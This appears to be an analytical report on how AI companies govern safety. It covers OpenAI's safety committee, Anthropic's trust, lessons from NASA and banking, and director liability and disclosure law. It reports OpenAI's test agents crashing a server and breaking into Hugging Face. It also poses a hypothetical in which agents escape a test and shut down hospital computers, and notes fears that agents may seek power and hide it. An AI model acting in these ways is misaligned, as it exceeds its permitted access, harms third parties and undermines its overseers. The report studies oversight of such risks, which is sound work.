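*Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) compared ways of getting more women and Black people into management. It surveyed 708 private US workplaces about the programmes they had adopted, then matched the answers to their yearly staffing reports from 1971 to 2002 to see how the mix of managers changed after a workplace adopted a programme.

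Making somebody responsible for diversity did the most to increase it among managers, while training meant to reduce managers' bias did the least. After a workplace set up a diversity committee, the odds that a manager was a Black woman rose by about 27%, a white woman by about 19% and a Black man by about 12%. Appointing full-time diversity staff raised the odds by roughly 10% to 15%. These increases can be small in absolute terms. If Black women held 2% of management jobs, a 27% rise in the odds would bring them to about 2.5%.

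Shared programmes such as training and mentoring also worked better in workplaces that had made someone responsible for the results, which counts against OpenAI's view that ethics needs no single owner. But the owner could be a committee rather than one executive. Committees usually bring together people from several departments, and they did at least as well for women as specialist staff did.

*Rage against the Iron Cage* (2015), by Dobbin, Kalev and Daniel Schrage, examined diversity reforms at 816 US workplaces over 30 years. Rules that took decisions away from managers, such as compulsory job tests, tended to backfire because managers resisted them. Programmes that asked managers to help recruit people did better. Monitoring by a diversity manager or a federal regulator improved the results of these reforms. A safety department that only hands researchers rules may meet the same resistance,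 which is a point in favour of embedding safety in research teams.

Evidence from universities is less encouraging. *The Impact of Chief Diversity Officers on Diverse Faculty Hiring* (Bradley, Garven and colleagues, 2018) examined large American universities between 2001 and 2016 and found no significant evidence that appointing a chief diversity officer changed the existing trend in hiring academics or administrators from underrepresented groups. In most universities, departments choose their own academics, so a chief diversity officer has little control over who is hired. A head of AI ethics may be in the same position if product teams decide how a model behaves.

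The evidence on chief sustainability officers, who manage a company's social and environmental effects, is also divided. Fu, Tang and Chen (2020), in *Chief sustainability officers and corporate social (ir)responsibility*, studied S&P 500 companies from 2005 to 2014. According to outside ratings, companies with such an officer in top management did more good and, more markedly, less harm. The ratings are a weak measure because a sustainability officer's duties include presenting the company well to the raters.

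*Do Chief Sustainability Officers Make Companies Greener?* (Kanashiro and Rivera, 2019) studied heavily polluting American companies and found that the link between having a sustainability officer and a company's environmental record depended on how strictly the government regulated its industry. An executive who warns that a plan will break the law has a stronger argument than one who says it is irresponsible. OpenAI's safety leaders mostly have to argue from the company's own framework.

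### NASA before and after Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing about 82 seconds after launch. Engineers suspected damage and tried to get pictures of the wing in orbit, but the managers in charge did not get them.

The *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2003) attributed the accident as much to NASA's organisation as to the foam strike. The shuttle's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for funding, which weakened their independence as advisers. They attended the meetings about the foam but said little. The programme was under pressure to finish a stage of the International Space Station by February 2004, and managers had a screensaver counting down to that date.

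NASA's safety staff were close to the work and knew the vehicle well, but engineers with the relevant knowledge had no route to a decision-maker who was not also worried about the schedule. The accident is therefore a serious objection to relying only on safety staff embedded in teams.

NASA had already tried to fix this after the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, by creating a safety office at headquarters whose head reported to NASA's chief. The Columbia board found that this office could set policy but had no direct authority over the shuttle programme's safety staff. For 17 years, the rest of NASA's safety staff lacked the independence that its top safety executive had.

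The board recommended a technical authority with its own budget and no responsibility for cost or schedule. The authority would own the technical requirements, and nobody could waive one without its consent. The board based this partly on the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which separates the manager who delivers a submarine, the engineers who own its technical standards and the staff who check compliance. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, when the programme began. It has lost one since, which had not been through the programme. Better designs must explain part of the improvement.

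NASA revised its technical authority within a few years of creating it, moving it to the engineering leaders at its centres. They were closer to the hardware but still outside the shuttle programme's chain of command, a compromise between embedding oversight in the teams and keeping it independent.

The shuttle flew 22 more times without losing a crew, but this is weak evidence for the reform. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate there was already about a 68% chance that the next 22 would all return safely.

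### When a safety post changes nothing

The sociology paper *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) offered a general explanation for cases like NASA's headquarters office. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt offices and procedures partly because outsiders expect a respectable organisation to have them. If the new office would get in the way of the work, the organisation keeps the two apart, which they called decoupling, and the work goes on as before.

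A safety executive may have little effect on product teams even if the managers who created the post believe in it and the executive works very hard. The executive writes policies and gives talks, while the product teams have their own targets and carry on as before.

Westphal and Zajac (2001) showed how to measure decoupling in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*. They compared the share buybacks that large American companies had announced with the ones they went on to carry out. Companies were more likely to announce a plan and not follow it when their top executives had more power over the board. For a safety post, the equivalent is to compare what a company says the post does with what happens to its models. An investigator with access to a company's records could check several things:

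1. Did the holder's objections ever change a release, and did the company record the reasons?
2. Did the safety tests finish before the company fixed the launch date?
3. Did product teams consult the holder while they could still change the design?
4. Did launches slow down while the post was empty?

OpenAI had no announced head of preparedness between spring 2025 and February 2026, but it released GPT-5 in August 2025, so the post was not essential to a launch. OpenAI said at the time that it had spread preparedness work across several teams. The tests may therefore have continued without a head, which would reduce the importance of the post but not of the work.

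OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that its safety work as a whole was not for show. There is no comparable public evidence about the head of ethics, Bakalar. Bakalar may have changed how OpenAI's models behave in dozens of small ways, but outsiders cannot identify any of them.

A lack of objections does not by itself show that a safety review is a formality. Suppose that one launch in ten should be delayed and that a working review always catches it. The chance of no delays in 12 launches, the number Robinson wrote reports on, would still be 28%. Over 30 launches the chance would fall to about 4%, and an investigator should start to suspect that the review was a formality.

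### The three lines model

Banks and other large companies often use the three lines model to combine embedded and independent work. The Institute of Internal Auditors publishes the best-known version. One group manages a risk, a second challenges how the first manages it, and a third checks that both do their jobs. The table adapts the model to an AI company.

| Line | Who | What they do | Whom they answer to |
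|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | Research and product teams, including embedded safety staff | Find and fix problems while building a model | Head of research |
| Risk function | Specialists who do not build or sell models | Set standards for tests, challenge the results and sign off on releases | Chief executive, with direct access to the board |
| Internal audit | Auditors with technical training | Check whether the operators and the risk function followed the rules | Board |

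Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, proposed this arrangement for AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). He argued that it could reveal risks nobody was covering, make existing safety practices more effective and help the board oversee management. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), he argued for the auditors in particular. Dangerous capabilities can appear in a model without warning and go undetected, and he thought AI developers did not seem to follow best practice in risk management.

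Under this arrangement, researchers might test how well a new model can carry out cyberattacks, and the risk function might repeat some of the tests and refuse to approve the launch until it had more evidence. An auditor would later check the dates on test reports against the approval dates for several past launches. An auditor could have told OpenAI's board about the rushed tests of GPT-4o in 2024.

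OpenAI already has parts of this structure. Its Safety Systems organisation now sits under a research executive, so it belongs mostly with the operators. The Safety Advisory Group resembles a risk function without a veto. Internal auditors would give the board's Safety and Security Committee information independent of the executives it supervises.

Many banks had some version of the three lines of defence model before the 2008 crisis and took ruinous risks anyway. In *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions*, Arndorfer and Minto (2015) attributed these failures to traders' incentives to take risks and to weak checks on them, because the staff meant to challenge traders often lacked independence or did not understand the products well enough. They proposed adding regulators and outside auditors as a fourth line.

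Schuett also acknowledged that auditing slows a company down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on auditors' ability to recognise bad practices. This last limit is serious in AI, because few people can judge a test for deception and most of them already work for a developer.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) considers what auditors examine beyond single models, how much technical information they see, whether they are employees or outsiders, and how often they report. An outside firm is harder for managers to control, but giving outsiders full access to a model increases the risk that its secrets will leak. A yearly audit might suit a bank, but an AI company could release several models between audits.

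The risk function and internal audit can both be small. Most safety staff could stay in the research teams, where OpenAI has put them, while a small office outside those teams held the right to refuse. This arrangement answers OpenAI's argument about knowledge if some of the office's staff have recently done the research. The head of the office would also need protection from dismissal, as bank risk officers have in some countries.

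### What does not carry over from banks

A bank makes thousands of loans a year and learns within a few years which ones failed, so its risk managers can find out whether they are too strict or too lax. AI companies get no such feedback about catastrophes. If a head of safety delays a model that might have helped someone build a biological weapon, nobody will ever learn whether the delay prevented an attack. If a chief executive thinks the safety staff are too cautious and they think the chief executive is reckless, neither side can be proved wrong until it is too late.

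Banks also work under settled rules. Regulators tell them how much capital to hold and inspect their risk departments, so a CRO who objects to a trade can often cite a rule that the bank did not write. The thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework give a safety executive some similar support for objections about cyberattacks and biological weapons, but not about deception.

The bank evidence applies better to everyday harms, such as bad medical advice or replies that worsen a user's distress. These happen often enough for a company to count, so it could compare how often they follow product changes approved by an independent reviewer and similar changes released without review. NASA is the closer comparison for catastrophic risks. It too had few accidents to learn from and faced a deadline, and the engineers who understood the danger had nobody independent to report it to.

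## What can a board do, and can its members be held liable?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model, but no published rule lets it choose the head of safety or gives it a say when that person leaves. OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, where directors who ignore a serious risk can be personally liable. But shareholders must show that the directors acted in bad faith, and they rarely succeed.

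### How OpenAI's safety committee became independent

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) was much weaker at first than it is now. OpenAI (2024) announced it in late May 2024, about two weeks after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left. Its job was to make recommendations to the full board. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of the four directors leading it, so he was helping to advise the board on the safety of his own company. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, the first members also included Aleksander Madry and Lilian Weng, who worked on preparedness and safety systems.

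OpenAI rebuilt the committee that September. Zico Kolter became chair, Altman left, and the committee gained authority to delay a launch over safety concerns, as Peters reported for The Verge. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer. Company leaders were to brief the committee on safety tests for major releases. OpenAI declined to tell Obsolete why Altman left. His departure made the committee more independent of management, but the staff who ran safety were no longer listed as members either.

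In late 2025 Kolter said the committee's work covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues", from weapons to chatbots that damage people's mental health, according to Fortune (2025).

### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities, including OpenAI's nonprofit, and could have opposed the change. They agreed not to in return for a set of commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the full California terms, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar ones. These matter most for safety:

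- The SSC remains a committee of the nonprofit, and a contract with the company gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is below the company's own danger thresholds.
- Its chair cannot be a director of the company, but can attend all the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
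- When the company's directors decide a safety or security question, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The company must give the nonprofit the staff and access to models that it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

This gives the committee more power than anyone has under the Preparedness Framework, where a model below the thresholds normally goes ahead. Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett said the deal envisaged a "pretty active role" for the committee, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

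The California agreement is also enforceable. A San Francisco court would settle any dispute, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's written consent. However, OpenAI can change the committee's authority with only advance notice. The board resolution and contract that define this authority are not public, so outsiders do not know which decisions count as "safety and security".

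Neither set of commitments mentions a head of safety. OpenAI does not have to consult the committee before appointing or removing one, or tell the attorneys general when the post is vacant. The nonprofit's board could still intervene, because it appoints and can remove the company's directors, who can dismiss the chief executive, but using those powers in a dispute over a vacancy would be extreme.

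A more practical option may be for the committee to refuse to approve a dangerous model until OpenAI names someone responsible for the safeguards. The agreement might allow this because it does not define the "mitigation measures" the committee can require. Nothing public suggests that the committee has tried this.

### How the committee has used its power

When the deal was announced, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory". He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was no evidence the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

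In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by lawyers and campaigners who opposed the restructuring, calls this encouraging but points out that outsiders don't know when or why the committee acted. The lack of resistance is also hard to interpret without knowing how long the delays were, because a company can easily accept a few extra days of testing.

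The same review found no public sign that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help the committee oversee the company. The committee's members are part-time directors who depend on management for information about the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The nonprofit's board can demand staff from the company, so the lack of staff looks at least partly like the board's own choice.

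OpenAI has not disclosed whether its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) heard about any of the warnings that came before its AI agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by the agents to a cybersecurity test on 27 June 2026, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later, and the agents then broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI said afterwards that the SSC would oversee its investigation.

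In a letter to Altman on 9 September, the US senator Richard Blumenthal asked when the committee had learned of the breaches and asked for any recommendations that the board or company had rejected (Blumenthal, 2026). The answers would show more about the committee's power than the documents that define it.

Some safety staff did have contact with directors, though this apparently did not protect one of them from being fired. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI fired in the autumn, had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable. Korbak and colleagues wrote in their letter to the committee that he had done this work in discussion with board members and senior executives.

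### Paul Christiano's appointment

On the day of Blumenthal's letter, OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit.

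Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that the official was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, but the OpenAI Foundation described him as only a non-voting observer on the company's board. The difference matters because OpenAI had promised that, within a year of the restructuring, a second director besides Kolter would serve only on the nonprofit's board. In early September, all of the nonprofit's ten directors except Kolter sat on both boards, according to Not For Private Gain.

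Christiano appears to fill that gap, about seven weeks before the deadline. The California agreement refers to a "current" director, which could mean someone already on the board in October 2025. Delaware's version does not include the word, and California's attorney general seems unlikely to object to him for that reason.

Christiano (2026) explained why he joined in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He saw "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and described these figures as subjective beliefs. His main worries were that AI that can do AI research might improve itself very quickly, and that companies train their agents to earn as much reward as possible, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing.

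He did not think that the industry, including OpenAI, was on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. But he believed that OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion", and that a company could slow development on its own. He wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour they could verify.

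He also held a government post, which some reports exaggerated. 凤凰网's *OpenAI新任董事会高官：人类正在失去对AI系统控制，后果严重* (2026) called him the head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests advanced models. The OpenAI Foundation said he was a senior technical adviser there and would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

凤凰网 reported discussion of a possible conflict of interest and said the US government had not responded. Begeek's *Paul Christiano rejoint OpenAI en pleine crise sur la sécurité* (2026) said recusal was unlikely to end suspicions about the industry's influence on the rules.

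Recusal prevents the most obvious conflict, judging OpenAI's models for the government while helping to govern OpenAI. It does not stop him from advising on general standards that OpenAI would have to meet. He may also know things about rivals' unreleased models from his earlier work at CAISI. But a committee that wanted a member able to judge safety tests independently would have had trouble finding one with no conflicts.

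### The removal of Sam Altman in November 2023

The greatest power OpenAI's board has is to remove the chief executive, and it has done so once. On 17 November 2023 four of its six directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Sutskever, D'Angelo, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. They had a clear legal right to do this because the nonprofit controlled the business and no investor had a vote.

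Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to leave. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman was back in under a week, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats. Fortune described the three as the directors focused on AGI safety.

It is less certain whether the dispute was about safety. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events for the new board and concluded that the previous directors had acted within their authority. It attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust, not to concern about product safety or the pace of development. Toner later said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Both accounts could be right, since directors who cannot trust what the chief executive tells them about safety have lost their main source of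 information.

OpenAI's board could fire Altman, but it could not make employees stay. It had given staff and investors almost no explanation, so they had little reason to take its side. The episode started the push to restructure OpenAI, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*.

The power to halt a single model is easier to use. If the SSC delays a launch by a month, the chief executive keeps the job and employees lose very little, so nobody has much reason to revolt. This fits Kolter's testimony that the committee met no resistance. A long halt shortly before OpenAI's IPO would be a much harder test, because staff hope to sell their shares then.

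### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gives some of the power to choose its directors to an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust holds a special class of share, Class T, which pays nothing but lets the trustees elect directors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the five trustees have backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security, and are meant to have no financial interest in the company. The number of directors they elect has grown in stages, as lawyers explained in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

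*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the Trust had the right to fill four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board. Ordinary shareholders had elected two directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred shares had elected one. The Trust had not filled the seat Jay Kreps left when he resigned in May, so the board had three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. Anthropic's charter allowed the chief executive, Dario Amodei, to break a tie, so he could have decided a vote that split between the two groups.

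Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, describes the structure it planned for its IPO. The Trust will generally elect and remove the majority of directors. The seven co-founders will control a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the other directors. Other employees will receive Class E shares, which carry votes only on limited matters.

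Outside investors will have little chance of forcing Anthropic to drop a safety measure, because they could not elect a majority of the board even if they bought every share on the market.

The Trust is weaker against the people who run the company. According to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Anthropic had earlier explained that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Lawyers quoted in the post described this as "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees. According to loops, the charter itself lets nobody convert the Class T share without the Trust's agreement. From this, loops inferred that any way of dismantling the Trust must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. After the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*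 that the founders and employees could together overrule the Trust.

At OpenAI in 2023, employees and a popular chief executive defeated the board by threatening to leave. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's founders and employees could override the trustees by vote. That power might be sensible if the trustees behaved erratically, but the Trust would offer the least protection when the founders and staff agree on a mistake.

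The Trust does not appoint Anthropic's safety leaders either, but it influences them through the directors. Mowshowitz thought it looked more like a body for good governance than for AI safety. Its trustees do speak publicly, in the closing commentary of Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026).

### Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX

The other large developers are parts of bigger companies, whose boards deal with AI alongside everything else. Microsoft has assigned oversight of responsible AI to its board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. In 2024 a shareholder in Alphabet, Google's parent, proposed adding AI to the duties of the board's audit committee. Alphabet opposed the proposal as unnecessary, and it failed. Neither company has publicly given a board committee a power like the SSC's to halt a model.

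Privacy regulation offers a useful precedent for protecting safety executives. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, the Federal Trade Commission made Facebook (now Meta) set up an independent privacy committee on its board. The committee must approve the compliance officers who run the privacy programme, and only the committee, not chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, can remove them. OpenAI's undertakings, made six years later, contain no such protection for a head of safety.

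SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February 2026, moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Texas has since allowed companies to bar shareholders with small stakes from suing directors on the company's behalf. The Delaware cases below may therefore be of little help to someone unhappy with how SpaceX's board oversees AI.

### The oversight duty, case by case

Directors owe their duties to the company, so the company is normally the one to sue them. Since a board seldom sues its own members, the law lets a shareholder sue on the company's behalf, which is called a derivative suit. Any damages go to the company. A patient or business harmed by a model cannot bring this kind of suit, but can sue the company directly.

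Directors' duty of oversight dates from *In re Caremark* (1996). Caremark, a healthcare company, had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors for patient referrals. No one showed that the directors knew. The Delaware judge William Allen approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing, but he wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them the information they need. He added that a claim for breach of this duty was possibly the hardest in corporate law to win.

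Delaware's Supreme Court adopted the rule in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Under it, directors are liable if they utterly fail to set up any reporting system, or if they have one and consciously fail to monitor it. In both cases, they must have known they were not doing their job.

For years, almost every such claim failed early, until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received reports of contamination for years, but the board had no committee on food safety, no regular time for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report problems. The company followed some food safety regulations and had inspections, but the Delaware Supreme Court held that this was not enough, because the board itself had made no effort to monitor a risk that was "mission critical" for a company that sold only food. The case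 later settled for $60 million.

The 2021 Boeing case applied the same reasoning to aircraft. Two 737 MAX planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not discuss it regularly. The court let the claim go ahead on two grounds: the directors had failed to set up a system to monitor safety before the first crash, and had then treated that crash mainly as a problem for the company's image. Their insurers paid most or all of a $237.5 million settlement, and Boeing agreed to add a director with aviation safety experience.

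The board of a company that sells advanced AI models would find it hard to argue that model safety is less central to its business than food safety was to Blue Bell's.

McDonald's (2023) extended the duty to officers, the senior executives who run a company day to day. Shareholders accused David Fairhurst, the company's global head of human resources, of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment and of harassing staff himself. The judge, Travis Laster, ruled that officers must also watch for serious problems, generally within their own area, and report them upwards. By this reasoning, a head of AI safety or a chief executive who hid alarming test results from the board could be personally liable.

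In a second ruling five weeks later, Laster dismissed the claims against the directors because they had responded to the warnings. With those claims gone, the board was free to decide for itself whether the company should sue Fairhurst, so Laster dismissed that claim too.

### Why most claims fail

Bad faith is hard to prove, because a director who is merely careless, slow or badly informed is not acting in bad faith. Delaware lets a company's charter protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most charters do, but no charter can protect them from liability for bad faith. The shareholder therefore has to show that directors knew they had a duty and chose to neglect it.

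Shareholders also have to show this before they can question anyone under oath. They can demand to inspect certain company records, but in 2025 Delaware narrowed these mainly to formal material such as minutes and board papers. They must then usually explain why the board could not fairly decide whether to sue, for instance because at least half of the directors face a real risk of liability. If the minutes show regular discussions of safety, the case will probably fail.

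The most worrying precedent for anyone hoping to sue an AI company's board involves SolarWinds, a software company. In 2020, hackers inserted malicious code into one of its updates and used it to get into the networks of government agencies and large companies. Shareholders sued, alleging that the full board had received no reports on cybersecurity for more than two years. A Delaware judge dismissed the case in 2022. SolarWinds had assigned cybersecurity to board committees, and the judge found the reporting poor but not in bad faith. He also stressed that the directors had not knowingly let the company break the law.

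That last point separates most of the successful claims from the rest. Blue Bell and Boeing were both subject to safety regulation. Meta's shareholders accused its directors of letting Facebook violate a Federal Trade Commission order on user privacy, and the defendants settled for $190 million during the trial in 2025. Courts are reluctant to punish directors for taking business risks, even foolish ones, but Delaware law never allows directors to break the law on purpose for profit.

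AI companies have had few binding safety rules to break, but this is changing. Not For Private Gain notes that under California's law on advanced AI, a large developer that does not follow its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The fine is trivial for OpenAI, but the law could matter more to its directors because it could make a broken safety promise a legal violation. A board that knew about such a violation would be in a much worse position than SolarWinds' board was.

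### What public benefit status adds

Public benefit status mostly protects directors. It lets them hold back a profitable model, and if they release one instead, they can usually say that they weighed the public's interest and concluded that release was justified. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* points out that the board decides how to weigh the competing interests.

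The public cannot sue over that decision. Under Delaware law, only shareholders who own at least 2% of the company's shares can sue. If the company is listed, owning $2 million worth of shares is enough when that is less than 2%. Directors satisfy the law if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and made a decision that a reasonable person could have made.

OpenAI's charter is stricter because it forbids directors to consider shareholders' profits when they decide a safety question. If the minutes showed a director arguing against a delay to fix a known flaw because the delay would hurt the share price, they would be evidence that the director had broken the charter, even though the same argument would be normal in an ordinary company. A director who knowingly breaks the charter is probably acting in bad faith.

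The rule leaves a gap because Kolter and Christiano, who have the most direct power over releases, are not directors of the company. Its shareholders therefore could not easily sue them for failing to use that power. The nonprofit has no shareholders, but Delaware's attorney general represents its beneficiaries, in OpenAI's case "all of humanity", and could take its directors to court. However, an attorney general has many other responsibilities and may prefer to raise concerns privately rather than sue.

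### AI cases in 2026

As of early December 2026, no Delaware court appears to have ruled on an oversight claim about the safety of AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic were privately held for most of the year, and their shareholders were mainly investors, employees and business partners with a lot to lose from a public dispute. IPOs will add thousands of shareholders with no such ties.

In the biggest case about OpenAI's governance, which concerned a different question, Musk accused Altman and Greg Brockman of betraying the company's charitable purpose. He sought tens of billions of dollars in damages and their removal from leadership, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The jury sided with OpenAI in May, and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU's *Live updates*, 2026).

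At the trial, David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's side called as an expert, testified that a board should discharge a chief executive who is not advancing a nonprofit's mission. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released a model without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct, Piedmont Exedra reported. He was describing good practice on assumed facts, and directors can fall short of good practice without being liable.

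Florida's attorney general took a different approach in June, suing OpenAI and Altman personally over alleged deceptive practices and harm to people in the state. Such a suit does not require proof that a board acted in bad faith. A chief executive may therefore have more to fear from consumer law than from shareholders.

### A vacancy followed by an incident

Suppose the head of safety at a Delaware AI company leaves at the start of January, and the post is still empty at the end of August. The company's agents then escape from a test and shut down a hospital chain's computers. The company pays $300 million in compensation and fines, and a shareholder asks for the board's records.

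The vacancy alone would almost certainly not be enough to make the directors liable. The law does not require a company to have a head of safety, and SolarWinds' directors escaped liability even though they went much longer without hearing about cybersecurity. A judge would ask whether information about safety still reached the board during those eight months, and what the directors did with it. The table shows how particular facts might affect the claim.

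| What the records show | Likely effect on the claim |
|---|---|
| A deputy took over, and a board committee discussed safety every quarter | Sinks it, unless the committee ignored a serious warning |
| The board has no safety committee, and nobody reported to it on safety before or after the departure | Helps a lot, as in *Marchand* |
| Reports to an existing committee stopped for eight months, and no director asked why | Helps, but probably not enough without a warning |
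| The departing head told the directors in writing that agents could escape from tests, and they did nothing | Helps a lot, because they knew |
| The directors discussed that warning, paid for new safeguards and misjudged them | Sinks it |
| The warning was about biological weapons, and had no connection with the tests | Sinks that part of the claim |
| The company's framework required the head of safety to approve such tests, and directors knew that they were going ahead without approval | Helps most, if the law requires the company to follow its framework |

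The chief executive might be easier to hold liable than the directors. If the deputy had reported two earlier escapes and the chief executive had kept them from the board, the claim would resemble the one in McDonald's. But the directors, who did not know about the escapes, would probably be entitled to decide whether the company should sue, and they might instead dismiss the chief executive or do nothing.

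A departing head of safety has unusual influence over whether directors can be held liable. If the executive sends only a polite resignation letter, the directors can later say they did not know about the problems. A written list of unsolved problems, addressed to the board, makes that defence much harder, and it harms the company only if the directors ignore it.

OpenAI is in a stronger legal position than the company in the example. It has a board-level safety committee, which Blue Bell and Boeing lacked, and that committee has delayed models. Dylan Scandinaro and Johannes Heidecke were also still in their posts when the trouble with the agents began, so a claim over Hugging Face could not be based on a vacant post. It would depend on whether the warnings of 27 June and 4 July reached any director before the tests resumed on 7 July. If no director received them, OpenAI's reporting system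 worked badly and needs fixing, but the directors would probably not be liable. If a director did receive them, a court would want to know why the tests continued.

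## What must a company disclose when a safety leader leaves, and what may that person say?

No general rule in the United States requires an AI company to announce that its head of safety has left. Listed companies must promptly report the exit of a few top officers, but safety leaders are seldom among them. California and the European Union require developers to describe how they govern safety, but a safety post can still become vacant without anyone outside the company knowing. People who leave can speak more freely than they could in early 2024, though the law mainly protects what they tell the authorities rather than what they tell the public.

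### Which departures a listed company must report

A company with shares on an American exchange must file a Form 8-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) within four business days of certain events. Item 5.02 of the form covers departures. Weil's *Form 8-K Triggering Events* (2025), a law firm's guide, lists the people it applies to: directors, the chief executive, the president, the chief financial, accounting and operating officers or anyone doing similar work, and the "named executive officers", who are normally the chief executive, the finance chief and the three other best-paid executive officers. Notice of an intended departure is enough to start the four-day period.

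A head of safety would normally get onto this list only if they were highly paid and the company counted them as an executive officer, meaning someone who runs a principal part of the business or makes policy for the whole company. If OpenAI were listed, Mia Glaese, its vice-president of research and safety, might qualify as an executive officer. Saachi Jain, who reports to Glaese, probably would not, however much OpenAI paid her.

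For an ordinary departure, a company's Form 8-K gives the fact and date but need not give a reason. The company must also report when an officer leaves a position listed in the form for another job at the same company. A similar rule for safety posts would have required OpenAI to report reassigning its heads of preparedness. In limited circumstances, a company may delay reporting a successor's appointment, according to WilmerHale's *Keeping Current with Form 8-K* (2024).

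The departure of a subsidiary's safety leader is even less likely to appear on Form 8-K. Under the SEC's guidance on the form (2017), a listed parent reports changes only among its own directors and principal officers. Alphabet would not normally have to report that Google DeepMind had lost its head of safety, nor would SpaceX have to report the same of xAI.

A company might still have to correct what it has already told investors. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not break the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, although a misleading half-truth can. A company that never mentioned having a head of safety can therefore stay silent when that person leaves. But if a company has told investors that an experienced head of safety reviews every model, and repeats this after the person has left and the reviews have stopped, shareholders who lose money may have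 a claim.

### Stricter rules for directors and auditors

When a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, the company has to describe the disagreement. It must also file any letter the director wrote about the disagreement, let the director respond by letter to the company's description, and file that response. A director of a listed AI company who resigned because the board had released an unsafe model could therefore put the dispute on the public record.

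At OpenAI, this rule would miss two of the most important people, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, because they are not directors of the company that would sell shares. Either could resign from the Safety and Security Committee in protest without triggering the rule. The trustees who elect most of Anthropic's board are not directors of the company either, so they could also resign in protest without triggering it.

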